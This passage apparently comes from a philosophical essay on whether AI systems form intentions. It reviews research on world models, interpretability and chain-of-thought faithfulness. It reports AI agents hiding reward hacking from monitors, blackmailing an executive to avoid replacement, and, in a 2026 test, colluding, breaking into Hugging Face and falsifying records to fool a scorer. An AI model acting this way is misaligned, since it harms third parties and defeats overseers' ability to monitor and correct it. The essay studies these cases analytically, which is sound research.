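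A system can also make the opposite error and change its behaviour when nothing relevant has changed. The more recent *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) varies a language model agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent performed about as well when the changes didn't affect the task's difficulty, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But it was sensitive to cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with its task. So if such an agent changes course after a tester adds a sentence about an ambulance, she can't conclude that it had been trying to get the user to call one. She would first have to try similar sentences that don't guarantee that an ambulance will come.

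## Do trained networks represent outcomes and choose by them?

A language model's internal computation determines whether it reacts to the wording of a prompt or to what its reply would achieve. Ward and colleagues' subjective definition of intention requires a causal model and a utility function to produce the choice together. A trained network might have a causal model without a utility function, or have both and not use them to choose.

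### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give a mathematical argument that sufficiently capable agents must have causal models. They consider an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes, as measured by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available. The changes include fixing a variable, shifting it by a constant, and mixing such interventions at random. The agent learns which change has happened but can't practise in the new conditions. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had the same treatment. To keep making good decisions there, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

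If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, an observer can reconstruct the causal model of almost any environment from the agent's policies. The reconstruction includes every variable that affects the agent's utility, even those the agent never observes.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a recommender must pick comedy or drama, and gets a utility of 1 if its pick matches the user's mood and 0 if it doesn't. It can't see her mood, but a bad day at work makes her want comedy with probability 0.8. We tell the recommender that with probability *q* she has had a bad day, and that otherwise something has put her in the mood for drama. The advantage of comedy over drama is then

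*q*(0.8 − 0.2) − (1 − *q*) = 1.6*q* − 1

so an optimal recommender picks drama when *q* is below 0.625 and comedy when it is above. An observer who knows the recommender's utility, but not the figure of 0.8, can raise *q* until the pick changes and then calculate the figure as 1/(2 × 0.625). Other mixtures reveal the other probabilities, and with them which variables affect which.

A real agent has some regret. If the recommender sometimes gives up as much as 0.05 in expected utility, it might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.59 and *q* = 0.66, and the observer can only place the probability between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the observer's error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

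For intention, the most important assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that affects its utility. This holds for a system that labels X-rays, because its labels don't change the patients' bones. But Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. In the tasks that Richens and Everitt cover, no variable lies between decision and utility, so the recommender in the example can match the user's mood but can't intend to change it. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

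### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do change the environment. They vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. A goal can be a sequence of things to achieve, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

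The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, and that the agent observes the state completely. It assumes nothing about how the agent learned, how it works inside or whether it is rational. Most of the theorem's assumptions fail when the agent is a recommender and its environment is a person using an app. Her tastes change, the recommender can't see her mood, and she may delete the app for good.

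Where the assumptions hold, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for goals of depth 101. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it is guaranteed some rate of success on long enough goals.

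This proof also relies on a switch, but between two bets. The observer gives the agent a choice of two goals, both of which require showing a certain clip to a certain kind of user ten times. The agent achieves one goal if the user keeps watching at most *r* times, and the other if she keeps watching more than *r* times. The agent commits to one goal with its first action. If the user keeps watching with probability 0.8, she does so at most seven times with probability 0.32 and at most eight times with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than *r*" up to *r* = 7 and on "at most *r*" from *r* = 8. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of her watching is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more repetitions would narrow the range.

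Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this less surprising by proving a version that requires only a low average failure rate over the test goals. In this version, the part of the error that comes from the agent's failures doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. The proof also covers agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a theorem that covers such agents too, provided that the agent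 always achieves more than half of the best possible success rate.

### What a competent agent can do without

A recommender that only has to keep the user watching for one more clip needs to know which clip is most likely to do that, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step, we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its policy. Many recommenders therefore don't need to represent these probabilities. The loss for Kuaishou's OneRec-Think, for example, is based on the next item a user turns to, not on where a series of items might lead her.

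An agent with a single long-term goal doesn't need much of a model either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward reveals *n* log *m* bits about the world, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of available actions. With 1,000 states and three kinds of clip, this is about 1,585 bits, just enough to list the best clip for each state. A full model would need a probability for each of three million combinations of state, clip and next state. Nayebi points out that no theorem can prove that an agent distinguishes between two states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

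This limitation matters most for the variables on which accusations of manipulation depend. The addictive recommender differed from the helpful one in using a craving to make people watch, but no recommender observes a craving directly, and different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour. Nayebi shows that when part of the state is hidden, competence requires a memory that separates histories with different predicted futures. A recommender could meet this requirement by predicting very accurately who will keep watching, without representing whether they watch from craving or enjoyment.

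Even a recommender that keeps track of cravings might not represent them as a cause of watching, and a craving counts as a means only if it produces the watching. Richens and colleagues point out that if the craving and the watching both appear in the next state, an agent can be optimal for every goal without having learned which causes the other. An agent that had to cope with changes to the environment itself would have to learn this, so the theorem about changing environments requires more causal knowledge than the one about changing goals.

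Ward and colleagues' definition fixes outcomes setting by setting, so it also requires knowing what the same user would have done under each policy, not just how often users in general would keep watching. None of these theorems supplies that knowledge, and Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the probabilities isn't generally enough to determine it.

Suppose that eight in ten users keep watching after an addictive clip and six in ten after an ordinary one. There are at least two ways this could come about:

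| What the user would watch | Addictive clips just add viewers | Tastes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Either clip | 6 | 4 |
| Only the addictive clip | 2 | 4 |
| Only the ordinary clip | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |

A recommender could show everyone addictive clips or show everyone ordinary clips. If addictive clips add viewers without losing any, the recommender intentionally causes two of the ten to watch by showing them, because ordinary clips would do as well if those two were certain to watch. If tastes differ, ordinary clips would do as well if any two of the four who watch only addictive clips were certain to watch. Each of the four then belongs to some smallest sufficient set, so the recommender intentionally causes all four to watch. A recommender can maximise watch time in both populations without learning which one it has, but an accusation that it intentionally caused a particular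 teenager to watch could depend on which population it has.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

Even where the theorems apply, they show only that an observer can work out a model from the agent's policy, not that the agent consults one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Similarly, a complete list of the fastest train connections between a country's towns does no planning, yet someone could infer a lot about the country's railways from it.

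The gap is wider than it might seem, because the observer in the proof looks only at the agent's first move in a limited family of bets. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 repetitions, there are about 100,000 such bets, and a table could store the right first move for each. Another 400 entries, giving the next step from any state towards any other, would let it carry out the bets. The observer would infer the same probabilities from this table as from an agent that simulated the future, although the table represents no outcomes and compares no alternatives when it acts. Ashton and Franklin similarly say that every reinforcement learning agent, once trained, looks up an action for the current situation without reflecting on it.

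A table can't cover everything, though, because the number of possible goals, as Cifuentes notes, grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A system that could handle all of them would need some way to calculate its answers, so the more general an agent is, the more plausible it is that it contains a working model. But this argument relies on storage being limited, and a network might save space in ways that look nothing like a causal model.

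The definitions of intention are about the agent's reasons, so they require the agent to be using the model. If a lookup table sends compulsive clips to a teenager, someone may have put them there because they keep her awake, but that fact plays no part when the table returns the next clip.

### Altering what a network represents

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing what the network does. The representation is a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers often find such patterns with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some property from the activations. A probe alone doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both.

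Richens and Everitt discuss an early experiment, reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by Kenneth Li and colleagues, on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board. When Li and colleagues altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training, so the network was using the representation. But the board is a present state, not an outcome, and the network had been trained only to predict legal moves, not to win.

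Sokoban is a better test because it requires planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or planning procedure. They used probes of the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These plans developed over several rounds of internal processing, and the agent solved more puzzles when it had extra time to process before moving.

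Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's activations by adding the patterns that their probes associated with a different route. The agent tended to follow the new route, even though it was worse. This is evidence that the agent represents where its pushes will take the boxes and acts on that representation. It is less clear that the agent chooses a plan *because* the plan gets the boxes onto the targets. The intervention changed the plan directly, so it doesn't show why the agent chose the original one. Testing that would require changing the agent's representation of where the targets are and seeing whether it makes a new plan.

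An earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024), found signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Jenner and colleagues tested the network that proposes moves, without the program's usual search through possible continuations. They replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly different position. This damaged the network's choice of move unusually badly when the square was the destination of one of its likely later moves. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These positions favour look-ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how often the network relies on it.

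For a language model, an outcome can be a word it will write later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

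The intermediate words changed to suit the ending, as they would if the model chose them to reach that outcome. But the outcome was a word in the model's own output, while accusations of deception concern what the reader comes to believe, and a model could plan its rhymes without planning any effect on its reader. A similar experiment on deception would have to find a representation of what the reader will come to believe, alter it and show that the message changes.

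Richens and colleagues have a more general worry that the reasoning behind such experiments risks being circular. Researchers conclude that a network has a world model because its behaviour changes sensibly when they alter its representations, but according to Richens and Everitt's theorem, behaving well under such changes already requires a causal model. This would be a serious problem for a proof that *every* capable agent has a world model. It seems less serious for a claim about one network, because the experimenters don't have to assume that its behaviour will change sensibly. When Li and colleagues altered the board, the network's predictions could have stayed the same or become nonsense.

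### Can we find a utility function?

A plan can guide an agent without showing what the agent values. The theorems about world models don't show this either, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues relate their method to planning, which uses the environment and the goal to find the optimal policy, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the environment and the policy to find the goal. Their own method uses the policy and the goal to find the environment. Even an observer who knows the environment needs optimal policies from several environments to fully determine the goal.

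Different combinations of the two unknowns can also produce the same choice. The recommender's switch from drama to comedy at *q* = 0.625 implied that *p*, the probability that a bad day makes her want comedy, was 0.8, but only because we knew that the recommender valued every correct pick equally. If it instead valued a correct comedy pick twice as much as a correct drama pick, it would switch where 2*pq* = 1 − *pq*, and the same switch would imply that *p* was 0.53. From this switch alone, we can't tell how much of the recommender's preference for comedy comes from the probability it assigns and how much from the value it places on a correct comedy pick.

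Classical results such as Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts *as if* maximising expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that we can assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts at random, though this would imply nothing about what the agent had learned.

Researchers can ask language models about their preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Larger models generally had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single utility function also generally predicted their answers better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

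Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell doubt that such methods measure a stable property of the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they tested leading models on cultural values and preferences. The results varied considerably with the format of the questions, and small differences in method could change the conclusion. A model that answers consistently in one format may therefore not have preferences that hold across formats.

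Inconsistency of this kind doesn't rule out intention, or people would have none. Ashton and Franklin review decades of psychology research showing that people violate the axioms of expected utility. For instance, people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and give too much weight to unlikely events. Someone whose choices change when the options are reworded can still intend to catch a train.

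But under the causal definitions, whether a model intends the extra viewing depends on specific preferences, such as the one between compulsive clips and a varied feed. If rewording the situation reversed that preference, the model might intend the extra viewing under one wording and not the other. We could accept this and ascribe intentions only within a particular context. We would then have to measure the preference in the context where the model acted, since its survey answers might come from a utility function that doesn't affect its actions there.

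A good fit also doesn't show that the preference produces the choice. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, which suggests that the models represent something related to these preferences. To show that the models use this representation to choose, researchers would have to alter it and see the choices change.

### What would count as an intention?

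Antony Duff requires that an agent act because of its belief about what the action might achieve. Together with Ward and colleagues' definition, this suggests that researchers would have to find, inside a network, representations of the outcome and of a link from the network's action to that outcome. The network's choice would also have to change when researchers altered the outcome or the link.

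Take the recommender that keeps a teenager watching until two in the morning. A probe that detects from its activations that she will stay up late isn't enough, because the same activations could just reflect that it is already one o'clock. The recommender must distinguish what will happen if it sends compulsive clips from what will happen if it sends others. Suppose researchers find representations of both predictions. They could then make three changes:

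- They alter the link, so that the recommender represents compulsive clips as having no effect on how long she watches. If it had been sending the clips to keep her watching, it should now prefer something else that it represents as having that effect.
- They alter the outcome, so that it represents her as certain to watch until two whatever it sends. It should then lose its reason to prefer compulsive clips, as in Alice's test.
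- They alter its representation of her lost sleep, if it has one, and leave the rest alone. If the lost sleep is only a side effect, its choice should stay the same.

Changing the link and the outcome separately also helps distinguish the two unknowns, since a belief about what clips do and a preference for long sessions would respond to different changes. We only need evidence that this outcome counts in favour of this action, not a utility for every possible world.

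Unfamiliar situations pose the same difficulty here as in CoinRun. If researchers force the recommender's activations into a state that training never produced, the recommender may send something else only because the change disrupted it. For comparison, they would need to make changes of the same size in unrelated directions, and check that the recommender still works normally in other respects. The new choice should also make sense given the altered representation, as the line ending in "habit" did.

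By this standard, the Sokoban agent represents an outcome that guides its behaviour, but Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plan, not its representation of what a push does. The rhyming model adjusted its words to fit a new ending, but that ending was part of its own action. Showing that a model intends to manipulate would require the same kind of evidence about an effect on another person.

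## Does a model's written reasoning state the intention it acts on?

Researchers who look for an intention in a network's activations first have to work out what each pattern stands for, whereas a chain of thought is already in words. Suppose a recommender writes this before it picks the next clip: "She closes the app after football. Diet clips kept her watching last night. Send diet clips so that she stays." The text names an outcome, a means and a reason for choosing that means over another. If GPT-4 had written something similar before hinting at a long yellow fruit in the "banana" game, Ward and colleagues might not have needed to infer its aim from changes in its hints.

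A model's written reasoning also looks like the reasoning or planning process that Carroll and colleagues require for intent, though they note there is no consensus on when to understand a system as reasoning in this way. If a model writes a paragraph about keeping a teenager online, that paragraph could be the process by which it picks a clip, a description of that process, or neither.

### Mentioning a goal and acting on it

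Suppose Alice writes "Water the beans so they'll grow" in her gardening diary, then waters them. She may have copied the phrase from a gardening book without thinking about it, in which case the entry mentions a goal but isn't evidence of why she watered the beans. Or she may have written the entry and watered the beans because she wanted them to grow. The entry then states her motive, although she would have watered the beans without writing it. Or she may be so forgetful that she waters only what is listed in the diary. The entry is then part of the cause, and she wouldn't water the beans if someone crossed it out first.

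The same three claims can be made about a chain of thought: it mentions a goal, it reports what drives the action, and it is part of what drives the action. In a causal model, let H be the network's internal state before it writes, T the text and A the action. The text is an accurate report if something in H causes both A and the matching words in T. The text is part of the cause if changing T changes A. The definitions of intention require the system to act as it does because of the outcome, so mentioning a goal isn't enough to show that the system meets them.

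A model's written reasoning can also cause an action while misreporting why the model leaned towards that action. Suppose something in the prompt biases a model towards answer B. The model writes a plausible argument for B that never mentions this influence, then chooses B because of the argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, but researchers would need a different experiment to test whether the prompt influenced the argument.

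### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reports what drives its answer by adding an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

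Those models are long out of date, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that were. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints that involved something improper, such as answers from unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models wrote more on average when they left the hint out, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

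Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks whose flawed scoring rewarded a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

So if the recommender's reasoning never mentions keeping the teenager awake, that is only weak evidence that it didn't intend to. The experiments are less informative about a goal the reasoning does mention. They count only cases where the hint affected the model's answer, so they don't measure how often a model cites a consideration that had no effect.

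People also omit influences when they explain their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. This omission doesn't imply that they had no intention of choosing good stockings. Likewise, when a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, its stated reasons are incomplete, but some of them may still be real.

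### Changing the text

Researchers test whether written reasoning helps cause a model's answer by changing the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, including easy science questions. On those three tasks, the answer was mostly determined before the model wrote any reasoning.

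An inserted mistake is a sentence that the model might never have written, and its reaction could be confusion, as with the networks in unfamiliar states. Paul Bogdan and colleagues avoid this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) by letting the model write the replacement. They go back to just before a sentence, have the model continue many times, and compare the continuations in which it writes something different with those in which it keeps the sentence. For a single action A and a sentence *s*, we can write the effect as

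Effect(*s*) = P(A | text so far, *s*) − P(A | text so far, a different sentence)

Suppose the recommender sends a diet clip in 80 of 100 continuations that include "so that she stays", and in 30 of 100 where it writes something else at that point. The phrase then raises the probability of sending the clip by 0.5, which is a large effect. If the counts were 80 and 78, the phrase would have almost no effect.

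In one problem, Bogdan and colleagues asked a model how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead. That sentence contains no calculation, but it made 19 much more likely. Across problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally mattered more than those that carried out a computation. This is encouraging for anyone who looks for intentions in the text, since one would expect to find them in plans.

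Uzay Macar and colleagues applied the method to motives in *Thought Branches* (2025). In their scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it, and also learns something embarrassing about him. Models in this scenario sometimes blackmail the executive, and their reasoning sometimes includes sentences about preserving themselves. Resampling those sentences changed the rate of blackmail only a little, even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

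This is evidence against the claim that the sentences helped cause the blackmail, but they may still have reported its cause. Resampling changes the words but keeps the prompt and the model's earlier text, so whatever produced the sentence may still produce the blackmail. The model can also write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly to keep similar content from coming back, and found that some planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

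Testing sentences one at a time can also miss reasons when there are more than the action requires. If Alice gave to charity for three reasons, any two of which would be enough, crossing out any one of them would not change her donation, and the tester would conclude that she had no reason to give. The remedy is to test sets of sentences, as Ward and colleagues do with outcomes, and look for the smallest set whose removal changes the action.

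### Tasks that need writing

The written reasoning affects the answer more when the model can't do the task without it. An ordinary language model computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use what the model computed for earlier ones, but that information also moves only upwards. If a calculation needs more successive steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. Changing that result would then change the answer, as changing a carried digit does in long multiplication on paper.

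This explains why Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended much more on the written reasoning in algebra than in easy science. It also limits what we can conclude from the unmentioned hints, because a model can use a hint that names the answer without working anything out. Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, replaced such hints with ones that required calculation (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). When the calculation was too hard for the model to do without writing it out, its reasoning nearly always showed that it was using the hint.

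A model that needs to write its steps may not need to state its purpose. A recommender might have to work out in writing which sequence of clips leads to the longest session. Its reasoning would show that it compared sessions by length, but need not include the aim of keeping the user watching. An observer would then infer that aim from what the calculation maximises, which is safer than relying on a stated aim but takes more interpretation.

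How much of its reasoning a model has to write down also depends on its design. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, roughly how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Forkast, a trade publication, attributes the less legible reasoning to a technique called recurrent depth, which generally means that a network passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. The network can then carry out more successive steps without writing any of them down.

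Forkast also reports that a measure of how well a model can control its own reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model that can hardly shape its reasoning on request would have trouble faking a motive in it, so Sol's low score was a reason to trust what it wrote. Astra's higher score removes much of that reason, though it doesn't show that Astra's stated aims are usually false.

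OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the argument from long calculations, but also means that Astra's written reasoning is least reliable on the tasks it could most easily do without writing anything out. None of these figures measures how often a stated intention is the one the model acts on.

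### When training rewards the text

Training can also stop a model's written reasoning from showing what drives its actions. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a coding agent that sometimes wrote that it would get past the tests without solving the problem (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). When they penalised such reasoning during training, the agent often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The reward for passing the tests still favoured cheating, and the penalty applied only to what the agent wrote, so the easiest way to get the reward and avoid the penalty was to cheat without mentioning it.

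Before such training, a sentence about cheating probably appears because the agent is about to cheat, but afterwards its appearance depends on which sentences the penalty has suppressed. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, as Gizmodo noted when Astra came out.

Training can affect a model's reasoning without targeting it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final reply, so training a model to sound considerate in its replies may make its reasoning sound considerate too. Training shapes the reasoning directly in Kuaishou's OneRec-Think, because the loss covers the rationale as well as the recommendation. If it writes a pleasant paragraph about a teenager's interest in dance, this is good evidence that its training rationales read like that. It doesn't establish whether the interest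 in dance affected the choice of clip, but someone could find out by resampling the paragraph and checking whether the recommendation changes.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why they did this, on behalf of METR and with help from the safety research group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

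The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks found one another on an unauthorised message board and within hours worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by other means. So instead of just submitting the flags, they set out to fool the scorer, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

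As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. So in a true model of the environment, breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. The break-in makes sense only in the agents' subjective model, and the main evidence for what that model contained is their reasoning and their messages to one another. Someone who saw only the break-in might well have guessed that they were after the answers.

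The direct evidence for the motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the agents' reasoning and tag every motive it expressed. The analysts tagged 97 agents with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 received both tags. Other tags included shared infrastructure or credentials (66), opportunistic exploration (44) and helping other agents (21). When an analyst had to name each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

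The tags show that the reasoning mentioned these goals. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, stays close to this evidence when he says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought. We can conclude that interest in the scorer *motivated* the attack only if we assume that the text reported the decision to join or helped cause it.

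Some of what the agents did supports that assumption. They carried on after they had the flags, so getting the flags can't have been all they wanted, though they might still have wanted to copy a worked solution that looked legitimate. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs under test, which would have let the agents swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, as an agent should when it learns that its plan won't achieve its goal. But its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

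Another agent had prepared a risky experiment on the scorer. It wrote that the existing evidence was already more than 90% convincing and that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own task. Minutes before submitting, it removed the experiment. Written reasoning is unlikely to come much closer to a comparison of expected utilities, and the agent's action followed the comparison.

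Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. One noted the problem and went on anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, another agent refused to take part after describing the attack as malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it amounted to social engineering. Written concerns like these seem to have affected what agents did in a few transcripts but not in most, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

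Written reasoning is better evidence of what an agent knew than of what it intended. Once an agent has written that the user authorised only the target server, those words are part of the input to everything it does next. METR (2025) concluded from earlier tests that AI systems know their cheating isn't what users want, and cheat anyway. Such knowledge helps to meet Ashton's condition that an agent foresee a result, but it doesn't establish what the agent was aiming at.

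### How confident were the investigators?

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and write that the attack "seemed" to have this motive. They had no time to check the tags carefully. They believe the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer. Agents also often lacked a clear idea of how the attack would help, and broadly hoped to find something interesting.

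A further weakness is that the analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. An analyst like this may give the explanation that the agent itself would have given, without finding out whether it is true.

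The other 95% or so were instances of an unreleased model that OpenAI had deactivated, so the investigators couldn't run it. The most useful experiment would have been to go back to the point where an agent joined the attack, replace its sentences about the scorer with others it might have written, and count how often it still joined. They could also have told it, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag. Researchers could still try this with Sol, but the result would apply to the other model only if the two reasoned alike.

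Some evidence suggests that the agents' written reasoning was candid. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small, successful tests of doing so, but they showed no sign of trying to doctor their reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise describes them as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If so, the reasoning was free of at least the most direct pressure to look innocent.

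### To understand the scorer, or to score higher?

OpenAI gives a different motive. It says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions, and that they attacked Hugging Face to try to find or steal them. Hilbert mentions a cybersecurity agent that broke into an unaffiliated company "all in an attempt to score higher in its evaluation". He is describing the same event, since he cites OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the July incident. He writes of one agent, while Wijk and colleagues count about 700.

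Hilbert's reading and theirs are compatible if understanding the scorer was a means to a higher score. Alice's test separates the two readings. Under either one, an agent that was certain to pass should have stopped. But suppose the agent already knew exactly how the scorer worked and still had no way to pass. It should then have lost interest in Hugging Face if it only wanted that knowledge, but might have kept looking if it wanted to pass by any route.

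OpenAI reports a result that comes close to testing whether the agents wanted to pass. In its own evaluations, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents that could pass honestly mostly had no use for the board, just as Alice has no use for a watering can when it rains. But agents with solvable tasks may also have finished before they came across the board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they worked. Still, the result supports Hilbert's description of the ultimate aim without relying on anything the agents wrote.

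His description fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chances of success. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. One still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run until others urged it on. It then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed that it had little left to lose, but that alone was no reason to end its run. The benefit was information for other agents, which couldn't raise its own score.

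Hilbert attributes any intention in the case to the people who set up the system, and he could trace this behaviour to them too. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes their improvised cooperation grew out of that training. It may well be right. But OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, and none of its staff intended one of them to end its run for the benefit of the rest.

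## Must an intention be an inner state of the system?

One of the OpenAI agents wrote that a sacrifice was rational, and then ended its run. Philosophers could agree on what happened in the transcript and still disagree about whether the agent intended to help the others, because they disagree about what an intention is. If a system has whatever intentions best predict its behaviour, a network could have intentions without containing a causal model or a utility function. Their absence matters much more if an intention is an inner state that represents an outcome, or a commitment that lasts until the system acts on it.

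### Dennett's intentional stance

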